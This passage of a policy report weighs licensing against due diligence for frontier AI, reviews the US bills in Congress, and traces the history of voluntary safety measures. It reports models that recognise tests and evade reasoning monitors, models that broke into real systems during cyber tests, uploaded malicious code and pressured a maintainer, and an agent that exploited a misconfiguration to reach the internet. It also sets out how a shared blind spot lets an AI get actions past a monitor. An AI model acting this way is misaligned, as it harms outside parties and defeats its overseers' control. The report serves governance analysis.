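The best argument for due diligence is that it applies throughout a model's development. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. Someone could steal it, or it could escape its developer's control. An authority that only approved releases would miss these risks. SB 53 addresses them by requiring large developers to assess the risks of internal use and send the state a summary, normally every three months. The state keeps the summaries confidential. Licensing could also cover development, as Mark and Scher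 propose, but officials would then have to make decisions inside a research process that changes daily.

Companies can also respond quickly. A developer that discovers a new kind of attack can change its filters the next day, whereas the nuclear regulator has needed more than a year to rewrite its rules, even under orders to hurry. But a developer can loosen its precautions just as quickly, and outsiders may take months to notice.

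Faster progress makes that delay more serious. METR assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July and published its judgement sixteen weeks after that date. If Anthropic was indeed improving its models twice as fast as before, they advanced as much in those sixteen weeks as they once did in seven months.

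## Licensing applied to catastrophic AI risk

A licensing authority that shared METR's doubts about Anthropic's threshold for automated research could have withheld approval until the company produced better evidence. Whether such a power would make AI safer depends on five conditions, which nuclear power, aviation and medicine mostly meet:

1. The law defines the thing that needs a licence.
2. Somebody can measure how dangerous it is.
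3. The authority has decided how much danger is acceptable.
4. The authority is competent and doesn't depend on the applicant.
5. The decision comes before the hazard.

Licensing can work without fully meeting all five conditions. Aviation regulators can't measure how often critical software fails, and Congress never defined "adequate protection" for nuclear plants. But all five conditions are hard to meet for frontier AI, especially measurement.

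### Defining a frontier model

A drug approval covers one substance and an aircraft type certificate covers one design, while AI laws usually identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as California does, and counts operations used in later fine-tuning toward the total.

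Computing power is a convenient trigger for licensing because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But it is only a proxy for danger, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. If the amount needed fell sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, far below the threshold. The July bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

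The bill's duties for "large" developers apply only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A start-up that spent $5 billion on a frontier model before selling anything would be exempt from them.

Models change after approval too, as developers retrain them and connect them to new tools. The bill leaves officials to decide which changes count as a "substantial modification". Boeing's 737 MAX, which flies under an amended certificate first issued in 1967, shows the danger of getting that decision wrong.

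The danger may come from a group of agents rather than a single model. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. Testing one agent alone might not have revealed that behaviour.

Regulators could manage most of these problems by revising the definition regularly. Defining a process is harder. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), a sceptic of new regulation, asks what a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that improves the process of building better AI) would cover. Developers already use coding agents to improve their training systems, and it isn't clear whether that would count.

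### Measuring the danger

In *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), Levy and Perl propose a form of statistical certification that borrows aviation's numerical limits. An authority would set an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs the system will have to handle. Testers would then sample inputs from that range and calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate, without having to look inside the model.

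Testers can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once, which they can't do with aircraft. By the calculation used for aircraft, three million tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million requests. Such testing is useful for a system with a narrow job, like detecting pedestrians.

A limit of one failure per million requests is far too weak for catastrophic risk. A model that answered a billion requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day and still meet it. To show that the model would cause a catastrophe less than once a century, testers would need to run about 110 trillion tests without a catastrophe, which is three times the number of requests the model would receive in that century.

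Sampling is also reliable only if the test inputs resemble the real ones. Someone who wants help with a weapon searches for a request that works rather than choosing requests at random.

The model may also behave differently in a test. OpenAI published a system card, or safety report, with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to extracts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card records that Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

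Suppose a model misbehaves in one real situation in 500, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised no tests, its chance of passing 3,000 in a row would be about 0.25%. If it recognised 90% of them, the chance would be about 55%. If it passed them all, the tester would certify a failure rate below one in 1,000, which is half the true rate.

Good results are also hard to interpret when a model can tell that it is being tested. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute later replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less but more often said that they were in a test. The newer models may be better behaved, better at recognizing tests, or both.

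### What a safety case could offer

If nobody can measure the failure rate, a developer can still argue that a catastrophe is very unlikely, as offshore platform operators do in their safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that an AI developer could use.

| Argument | Possible evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unable to cause a catastrophe | Tests of dangerous abilities | Testers may fail to bring out an ability, or the model may hide it |
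| Controls would stop it | Exercises in which attackers try to get past the controls | A real attack may use a method that nobody tried |
| It is able to cause a catastrophe but trustworthy | Its behaviour, training and internal workings | A model that recognises tests can look trustworthy |
| Credible AI advisers judge it safe | The advisers' record | The advisers may share the model's faults |

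The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, but this stops being true as models improve. Developers then have to rely more on controls. Suppose a model could do serious damage only by getting three harmful actions past a monitor that catches 95% of such actions. If the monitor's misses are independent, the model succeeds on average once in 8,000 attempts. If the monitor misses either all three actions or none, because they share a blind spot, the model succeeds once in 20.

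A regulator can't confirm the figure of one in 8,000, but it can send a second team to look for the blind spot. A safety case is valuable mainly because it states the assumptions behind its conclusion, so reviewers know what to challenge. Because each case covers one use in one setting, the regulator could let a company run a model on computers with no internet connection but refuse to let the company sell it.

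Safety cases have three serious weaknesses. They can leave out a hazard altogether, as Fukushima's owner in effect did with the largest tsunamis. The people writing them may start from the conclusion that the system is safe, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft. And a case for one version of a model may not hold for the next, which could arrive within weeks. OpenAI's findings on Astra suggest a further problem. A model that recognises tests weakens the evidence for its inability and trustworthiness, and if it also evades monitors, the argument from controls is weaker too.

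A safety case organises expert judgement but does not replace measurement. It still gives an authority a better basis for a decision than a developer's assurance that the risk is low, especially if the authority might actually reject the case.

### How much danger is acceptable

The July FRONTIER Act sets an unusually explicit standard, under which a developer has done enough when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, accounting for the probability and size of both.

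Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion, and the only catastrophe it could cause would kill a million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the total loss would be $10 trillion. The model would pass as long as the probability of the catastrophe was below 0.2%, or one in 500. Many people would find that risk far too high, especially those who would share the danger but get little of the benefit.

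The American nuclear safety goals would set a much stricter limit. Under them, a reactor may add no more than 5 in 10 million a year to its neighbours' risk of accidental death. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals its probability, so the same goal would limit the probability of such a catastrophe from AI to one in two million a year. No current method could show that a model meets that limit, so an authority that insisted on it would have to refuse every model with any plausible route to such a catastrophe.

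An authority could instead base its requirements on what testers can observe. For example, if a model could help novices make a biological weapon, the authority could require safeguards that outside experts have failed to break in six weeks of trying. Nuclear regulators similarly require a plant to survive a list of specific accidents. A rule like this for AI would set the same minimum for every developer, though it wouldn't reveal the probability of a catastrophe.

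The July bill also addresses the temptation to lower that minimum because a rival has. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get elsewhere, unless the only other source is another general-purpose AI model. Without that exception, once one company released a model with a dangerous ability, the same ability could become acceptable in every other company's models.

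### Who would judge

The obvious candidate to run a licensing system in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a group of AI safety researchers in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a pre-release gate would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry of assessors.

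The FRONTIER Act relies on private assessors but licenses them. An organisation that wants to verify the largest developers' safety must submit its methods to the Commerce Department and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It can lose its licence if models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. That gives verifiers a reason to be strict, which the auditors hired by Gujarat's polluting plants lacked. The penalty is less useful if a catastrophe is the first evidence that a verifier made a mistake.

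Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with weaker rules, under which evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Lorica sees a precedent in the credit-rating agencies that, before the financial crisis, gave top grades to bad mortgage securities from the banks that paid them. He also expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough experts, which is the strongest practical argument for using private testers.

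Government testers could have conflicts of interest too. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, much as the Atomic Energy Commission promoted the reactors it licensed. An authority that answered directly to the White House could also become lax or strict as quickly as political attitudes change. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September 2026 and signed a safety accord with AI executives later that month. Fixed terms for the authority's leaders and published reasons for its decisions would help, though Trump's dismissal of a nuclear commissioner in 2025 suggests that fixed terms offer limited protection.

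### The hazard can come before release

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but did not try to hide their actions.

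Other developers had similar accidents. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Irwin reports that OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Lorica, an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration in September to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused some training while it improved its safeguards.

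Expert government testers also had an accident. In the UK institute's July test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It reports that no harm resulted.

None of these incidents was close to a catastrophe. But requiring approval before release would not have prevented them, because they happened during testing, which is how a developer gathers the evidence for a license application. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, the outsiders affected by these tests had not agreed to take part.

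An authority could place a gate at any of three points.

| Gate | What the authority can examine | What the gate leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security, isolation from the internet, the developer's plans | Abilities that appear only in the finished model |
| Before internal use | Test results, monitoring, limits on the model's access | Accidents during training and testing |
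| Before release | All of the above, and safeguards against misuse by customers | Theft, escape and accidents inside the company |

In the summer of 2026, a licence would have been most useful if required before training. Officials could not have predicted what the models would do, but they could have determined whether the test computers had a route to the internet. Such a licence would resemble one for a nuclear site more than the approval of a drug, because it would cover the place and the operator as well as the product.

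Requiring approval before internal use matters most if the danger comes from AI that helps build its successors. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked the Senate in September for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. Lorica thinks requiring an evaluation before a model works on its successor is practical, but doubts that the developer's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to make companies deploy a model publicly for three to nine months before it does such work, since public use may not reveal what the model would do with a laboratory's research tools.

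This gate would also be the most disruptive, because developers constantly try new versions. An authority could avoid approving each one by licensing the research site and listing the changes that need its consent, such as giving a model control of training runs. Britain's nuclear regulator uses consent points similarly.

Approval before release remains important for open-weight models because nobody can recall the weights once the developer has published them for anyone to download. When a model runs on a company's own computers, the company can switch it off after release.

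### How voluntary is the current federal review?

The American government already reviews some models before release. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a shift in the administration's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. Around the start of June, an executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

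Under the framework, the government evaluates a participating company's model before the public gets access. In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that a final version was close but that many questions remained, including how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether they were truly voluntary.

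US export controls stopped access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The restrictions ended on 30 June and access resumed the next day. Export control is a separate legal power, but a company deciding whether to take part in a review now knows that the government has other ways to stop a model.

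Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the legally voluntary review already works much like a licence.

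An informal licence has disadvantages for both companies and the public. A statute could give companies published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. It could also protect the public if a president lost interest in the reviews or traded approvals for favours.

### The bills in Congress

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released draft text of the SAFE AI Act the day before. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

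| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who can stop it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval | Release waits |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | Release goes ahead if the model meets federal standards |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government | Release goes ahead |
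| Senate negotiators' draft | Still in dispute | The government, subject to challenge in court | Release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release goes ahead |

Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing scheme. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff 2026) argued in September that truly independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas.

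Hashim and colleagues nevertheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. The government would set the standards, and evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a specified level of human oversight. These powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Judging by the summer's incidents, covering internal use is probably worth more than requiring approval for release alone.

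Timing is the draft's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency powers as targeted at models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Officials might find it hard to prove that a danger is immediate when it depends on what a model could do later.

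Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would combine the two models. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and the government could block models it judged unsafe. The negotiators had not published any text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the plan in September.

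The last two drafts in the table differ in who has to persuade a judge. Under the senators' plan, a company would go to court to overturn the government's decision, whereas Anthropic's would require the government to go to court to block a model. The government would have to show an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to The News International. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group, complains that the judge must consider the harm from blocking a model but isn't told to consider the harm from not blocking it, Hashim reports.

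Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft does have good provisions on security, containment failures and automated research. The company called its policies "sensible". Its head of federal affairs later said the language overriding state laws was too imprecise and would change.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented in September, would permanently ban superintelligent AI instead of licensing it, and would create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Under a ban, regulators would not have to choose an acceptable level of risk for superintelligence, but the department would still need to define it and find a way to test for it.

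### Capture and barriers to entry

Any licensing authority risks capture by the companies it licenses. OpenAI once advocated licences for powerful models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, and critics suspected that large companies wanted rules their smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. The risk of capture seems especially high in AI because there are few developers, and most experts work for them, have worked for them or might want to.

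Self-assessment doesn't solve the problem of capture, because under due diligence the company makes the decision itself and has no need to influence an official. A captured authority is worse in one respect, because its approval could falsely reassure the public or, as with Roundup, remove a right to sue.

Licensing's effect on competition depends on the fixed cost of applying. If an application cost $10 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and double the cost of a $10 million one. Exempting smaller developers, as the FRONTIER Act does, avoids this problem for now. But if a dangerous ability became cheap enough for a small company to develop, legislators would have to choose between keeping the exemption and requiring a license for that ability.

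### Foreign and open-weight models

An American licensing requirement would not bind a laboratory in China, and Chinese companies publish the weights of very capable models. Strict American rules could therefore shift development abroad without preventing a dangerous model from being built.

A foreign aircraft manufacturer needs the FAA's approval before American airlines can fly its planes, and the size of the American market gives it good reason to apply. An AI authority could similarly require approval before a foreign company sells access to its model in the United States. This wouldn't stop someone from downloading published weights and running them privately. Cloud companies could check who rents large amounts of computing power, but those checks become less useful as models need less of it.

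The strength of the objection depends on how far ahead American developers are. If they lead by months, licensing can delay the first appearance of a new danger by at most about that long. That could still give software companies time to fix vulnerabilities or governments time to prepare for a biological attack. A longer delay would require comparable rules in other countries.

### Constitutional limits

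The First Amendment makes American courts very suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code, so a developer could argue that publishing a model is speech too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court accepted the licensing of films only if the censor carried the burden of proof and went to court quickly. Applying that rule to AI would reverse the main feature of a licence by moving the burden of proof from the developer to the regulator, and the result would look a lot like Anthropic's draft.

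Judges might well not apply the rule against prior restraint to model weights. Weights are more like a machine than a film, since hardly anyone publishes them to communicate an idea and a computer can use them to act. Governments have also occasionally restrained dangerous publications. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

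The argument is strongest for open weights, weaker for paid access to a model, and weakest for training and internal use, where the company isn't publishing anything. Requiring a license at those internal stages is therefore probably both safer legally and more likely to catch the hazard.

### Slow rules

Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which supports independent verification, warned in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He would rely on competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The nuclear regulator's recent record supports his warning, as it is late with its most important new rules even though nuclear technology changes far more slowly than AI.

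Congress can reduce the problem by putting the licensing requirement in the statute and letting officials update the technical criteria. Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and only Congress could strengthen the rules. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill was more gradual. It would have started with a federal evaluation programme and given officials 360 days to recommend permanent oversight based on what they learned.

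The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, so legislators can draft bills quickly. Quick drafting does not ensure passage, and any of these bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

Slow licensing delays useful models as well as dangerous ones, and the lost benefits could be very large if those models would speed up medical research. An authority with a few dozen expert staff and a strict default might cause long delays without learning much. The authority's funding therefore matters about as much as its legal powers.

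### When a diligent state must require a licence

International law treats due diligence and licensing as compatible. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its articles on *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. They cover lawful activities whose physical consequences could cause significant harm in another country, including those with a low probability of disastrous harm.

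Article 3 requires the state where the activity takes place to "take all appropriate measures" to prevent that harm or minimise the risk. The commission's commentary explains this as a duty of due diligence, and so an obligation of conduct. Article 6 then requires the state to make such activities subject to prior authorisation. Major changes and activities already under way also need authorisation, and the state must end it where necessary if the operator breaks its terms. Article 7 requires the state to base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm.

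The state owes its neighbours a duty of effort, and part of that duty is to run a licensing system. That system in turn places an obligation of result on the company. To get the licence, the company has to investigate its own risks, much as it would in human-rights due diligence, and then convince someone else that it has done enough.

The articles are not a treaty, and it is uncertain whether they apply to AI. An engineered disease would have physical consequences in every country, but a state could argue that the criminal who released it caused them, not the AI developer. The notification procedure in Article 8 would also be hard to follow. The state has to notify the countries likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their replies before it decides on authorisation. For an AI system that could cause a global catastrophe, that means notifying every country, and the developer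 might have replaced the model before the replies arrived.

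## How voluntary measures delay binding law or prepare it

Companies and professional bodies often set their own safety rules before a legislature does. These voluntary measures can delay a binding law or make it easier to pass, and sometimes they do both in the same industry.

### How they can delay a law

A voluntary programme can make a problem look solved. *Voluntary Regulation* (Inaraja Vera, 2025) describes the worry that people then stop asking how well the programme works and whether a stricter measure would work better.

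Voluntary action also lets opponents of a law tell legislators that companies have already acted. Some industries have been open about wanting to avoid regulation this way. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) quotes the technical director of the American appliance makers' association, who thought the only way to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the government". It also reports that Union Carbide, whose plant caused the Bhopal disaster, used the Responsible Care programme as a reason for refusing stricter environmental practices.

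In March 1995 six large Wall Street firms promised tighter controls on their sales of privately traded derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on some other asset. According to the Wall Street Journal, they wanted to avoid legal restrictions. In 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation. Eight years later, losses on them nearly destroyed the insurer AIG, and the US government committed about $182 billion to its rescue. Congress imposed rules in 2010. The firms' promise was only one cause of the delay, since the industry also lobbied hard and many officials believed the market would regulate itself.

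Finally, a voluntary standard can make a later law too weak. The three biggest American carmakers once ran a recycling partnership that did little more than set labelling standards for plastic parts, while Germany had a programme for dismantling and reusing whole cars. Companies that have invested in a weak standard have a reason to defend it, and legislators in a hurry may copy it.

### How they can prepare one

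A regulator that starts from nothing needs tests, trained people and evidence about what works. Voluntary measures can supply all of these and can start sooner than a law. In 2016, after talks with the American road safety regulator, carmakers with more than 99% of the market agreed to fit automatic emergency braking to new cars by 2022. Inaraja Vera reports that officials estimated a mandatory rule would have taken three years longer.

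The regulator issued a mandatory rule anyway in April 2024, with stricter requirements and a deadline of September 2029. Millions of cars already had the technology, so it was hard to argue that it was impractical. But the carmakers' trade association sued to overturn the rule in January 2025. The voluntary agreement had made a law easier to write, but it had also given the industry a lower standard to defend.

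The auditing methods that a strict AI law would need don't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues sort audits of frontier developers into four levels, according to how much confidence an outsider can place in the results. The best current audits reach only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible, so no developer could comply today with a law that required the top level. Brundage and colleagues recommend voluntary trials of such audits, which could make compliance possible.

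Companies that already take precautions may also want a law that binds their rivals. Innes and Sam (2008) list the desire for such a law as a possible motive for cutting pollution voluntarily, along with the opposite motive of discouraging campaigns for a law. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of American health and safety standards, finds that companies sometimes seek stricter standards for their own products and get them by choosing what scientific information to give regulators. Such support can produce a law quickly, but the companies will prefer one that costs their rivals more than it costs them.

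### A model of pre-emption

The published version of the paper by Maxwell and colleagues appeared in 2000. It contains the standard economic model of how companies pre-empt a law, meaning that they do enough voluntarily to stop anyone from pursuing it. The model uses pollution as its example and has three stages:

1. Companies decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. They can't reverse the decision later, for instance because they have built it into their equipment.
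2. Citizens see what the companies have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. A campaign costs money, because citizens have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If they campaign, the companies lobby against them.
3. The companies make and sell their products under whatever rules result.

Citizens campaign for a law at the second stage only if the extra cuts they expect from it are worth more than the campaign costs. The companies know this at the first stage, so they cut just enough to make a campaign not worthwhile, as long as that costs them less than a political fight.

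In an invented example, each tonne of pollution cut is worth $1 million to citizens and costs companies $500,000. If companies make no voluntary cuts, citizens spend $20 million on a campaign, companies spend $10 million opposing it, and the resulting law cuts pollution by 60 tonnes.

Now suppose the companies cut 48 tonnes first. A campaign would then cost citizens $18 million and bring the total cut to 66 tonnes. The total is higher than before because, in the model, a voluntary cut weakens the law by less than the size of the cut. The 18 tonnes added by the campaign would be worth exactly $18 million to citizens, so they have no reason to start one.

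| | Law after a campaign | Voluntary cut, no campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution cut | 60 tonnes | 48 tonnes |
| Citizens | $60m − $20m = $40m gain | $48m gain |
| Companies | $30m + $10m = $40m loss | $24m loss |

Both sides do better without the law, even though there is more pollution, because nobody pays for a political fight.

The size of the voluntary cut depends on how much it costs citizens to campaign. If a campaign cost more than $60 million, they would never start one, and companies would not need to make any cuts. As campaigning gets cheaper, companies have to offer larger cuts. If it becomes very cheap, they may prefer to fight the campaign rather than make voluntary cuts. Maxwell and colleagues therefore doubt that governments should always subsidise consumer groups. They also favour letting companies agree on cuts together, since each company acting alone would rather leave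 the expense to the others.

They tested part of the model on American data. From 1987 companies had to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, which made it much easier for campaigners to find out who was polluting. Over the next five years, releases of seventeen of these chemicals fell by 40%, although no regulation required it. Releases per dollar of industrial output were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups.

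The data are reasonable evidence that the threat of a law makes companies act. But they don't show which states would otherwise have passed a law, so they aren't evidence that the companies' action prevented one.

### When the public gains and when it loses

In the model, citizens gain from a voluntary cut because they can still campaign, and doing so would leave them with more than if the companies had done nothing. If they choose not to campaign, they must therefore be better off too. This reasoning depends on several assumptions.

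The cut has to be permanent. If the companies in the example went back to cutting 20 tonnes once the campaigners had dispersed, citizens would gain $20 million, half of what the law would have given them. Citizens also have to know how much the companies have cut. If they mistake a 20-tonne cut for a 48-tonne one, they will not lobby and will lose just as much. And the voluntary cut must not make citizens' lobbying much less effective, as it might if legislators stopped listening to campaigners once an industry had its own programme.

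Even when all these assumptions hold, a voluntary cut can improve on the law that a political fight would produce and still be far too small. In the example, removing each tonne of pollution is worth twice what it costs, so the best outcome would be to remove all of it. The model predicts that a political fight would produce too weak a law, partly because each citizen is tempted to leave the campaigning to others. This problem affects citizens more than companies because citizens are much more numerous.

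*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later paper by Egorov and Harstad, models how companies, activists and a regulator react to one another over time. It finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

However, voluntary measures do not delay binding law if none was coming. In that case, a weak agreement results from the lack of a law. Inaraja Vera argues that the alternative to a voluntary programme is often no regulation at all, for example in American agriculture, where farmers have a lot of influence over legislators. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, similarly suggests that governments may turn to voluntary agreements when political opposition has already made an environmental tax impossible.

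### If the remaining risk is catastrophic

If voluntary measures still left a risk of catastrophe, they should be very unlikely to dissuade well-informed citizens from campaigning for a binding law. Suppose a law would reduce the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 0.5% to 0.1%. It would be worth $40 billion a year, far more than the cost of a $20 million campaign to pass it.

But people may not know the probability, and the experts who could tell them may disagree or work for the companies. $40 billion shared among 340 million Americans is less than $120 each, so each has little reason to organise a campaign. Foreigners and future generations would bear part of the risk but can't lobby Congress. Companies might therefore prevent a campaign with measures that leave most of the danger in place.

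The length of any delay also matters more for AI than for pollution, because citizens could not correct a weak programme after a large enough catastrophe.

Suppose an industry has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If companies did nothing, a law would take effect in four years and reduce the yearly risk to 0.1%. Voluntary measures would reduce the risk immediately but delay the law. The table shows how long the delay could be before the sum of the yearly risks was as high as it would have been without voluntary measures.

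| Yearly risk under voluntary measures | Postponement that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 6 months |
| 0.5% | 5 years |
| 0.2% | 32 years |

In the middle row, for example, nine years at 0.5% with the voluntary measures add up to 4.5%. Without them, four years at 1% and five at 0.1% add up to the same figure.

Strong voluntary measures are therefore worth having even if they delay the law by decades, but very weak ones do harm if they delay it by more than a few months. Measures that bring the law forward are worth having however weak they are. Nobody can measure these yearly risks for AI, so legislators can't easily tell which row applies to them.

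### Experiments on support for regulation

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary environmental programmes reduce support for stricter government rules. They ran experiments on three groups that can press for regulation: voters, activists and government officials. The conservation organisation Audubon helped them reach the activists. The research covered six environmental issues, according to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*.

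Fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less likely to want much stricter regulation. This worked even on activists and officials, who know more about the subject than most voters and might have been harder to satisfy. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A single company that stays out may therefore sustain demand for a law, which gives the others a reason to recruit it.

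In a 2021 study in Switzerland, Dennis Kolcava, Lukas Rudolph and Thomas Bernauer similarly reported that voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure to regulate how companies behave abroad, the area that human-rights due diligence covers.

In real politics, campaigners would attack a weak programme, and their attacks might restore the demand for a law. Kolcava tested this in *Greenwashing and Public Demand for Government Regulation* with 2,112 people representative of Swiss voters. One group read an irrelevant text, the second read about companies' self-regulation, and the third read the same description followed by an accusation that the companies were greenwashing, or making themselves look greener than they were. The texts used real cases from two industries.

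The accusation made people rate self-regulation as less effective and doubt more that profits and environmental protection go together, but it changed their policy preferences only modestly. Kolcava concludes that short-term shifts in public support for regulation are unlikely to restrain companies. Exposing a hollow promise may therefore damage a company's reputation without doing much to bring about a law.

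These experiments are the best evidence for the delay mechanism because the researchers controlled which text each participant read. But the experiments measure what people say shortly after reading a text, not what a legislature does years later. Most voters never hear about an industry's safety code, and legislators also respond to lobbyists, courts and accidents.

### How aircraft licensing began

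After the First World War, almost anyone in the United States could buy a surplus military aeroplane and sell rides in it. In 1924 travelling pilots had about one death for every 13,500 miles flown. The Post Office's airmail service, which inspected its aircraft and examined its pilots, had one for every several hundred thousand miles. Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing body, also registered and inspected aircraft for insurers, but owners could fly without taking part.

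Aviation's leaders wanted a federal law because crashes by reckless pilots frightened away passengers and investors, and because states had begun to write their own rules. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, remarked that aviation was the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it. Several bills failed despite the industry's support.

Two events in 1925 changed that. In February Congress decided to hand airmail routes to private companies, which gave it a stake in the industry's reliability. In September a navy airship, the Shenandoah, broke up in a storm and killed 14 people. Colonel Billy Mitchell, an army airman, publicly accused the military's leaders of criminal negligence, and President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board to review aviation. The board recommended civil regulation, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. Officials certified the first aircraft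 design only ten months later.

Of the three histories, aviation best supports the view that voluntary measures prepare binding law, because airmail and the insurers had already shown what inspection involved. But the accident that helped trigger the law involved a military airship, which the law would not have covered. The 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon came thirty years after the law and led Congress to reorganise an existing system.

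### How drug approval began

American drug law also had a voluntary forerunner. From 1905, a council of the American Medical Association (AMA) reviewed medicines, and manufacturers needed its acceptance to advertise in the association's journal. A 1906 federal law banned false labels but required no safety tests. Supporters of a stricter law introduced a bill in 1933, and industry opposition helped delay it for five years.

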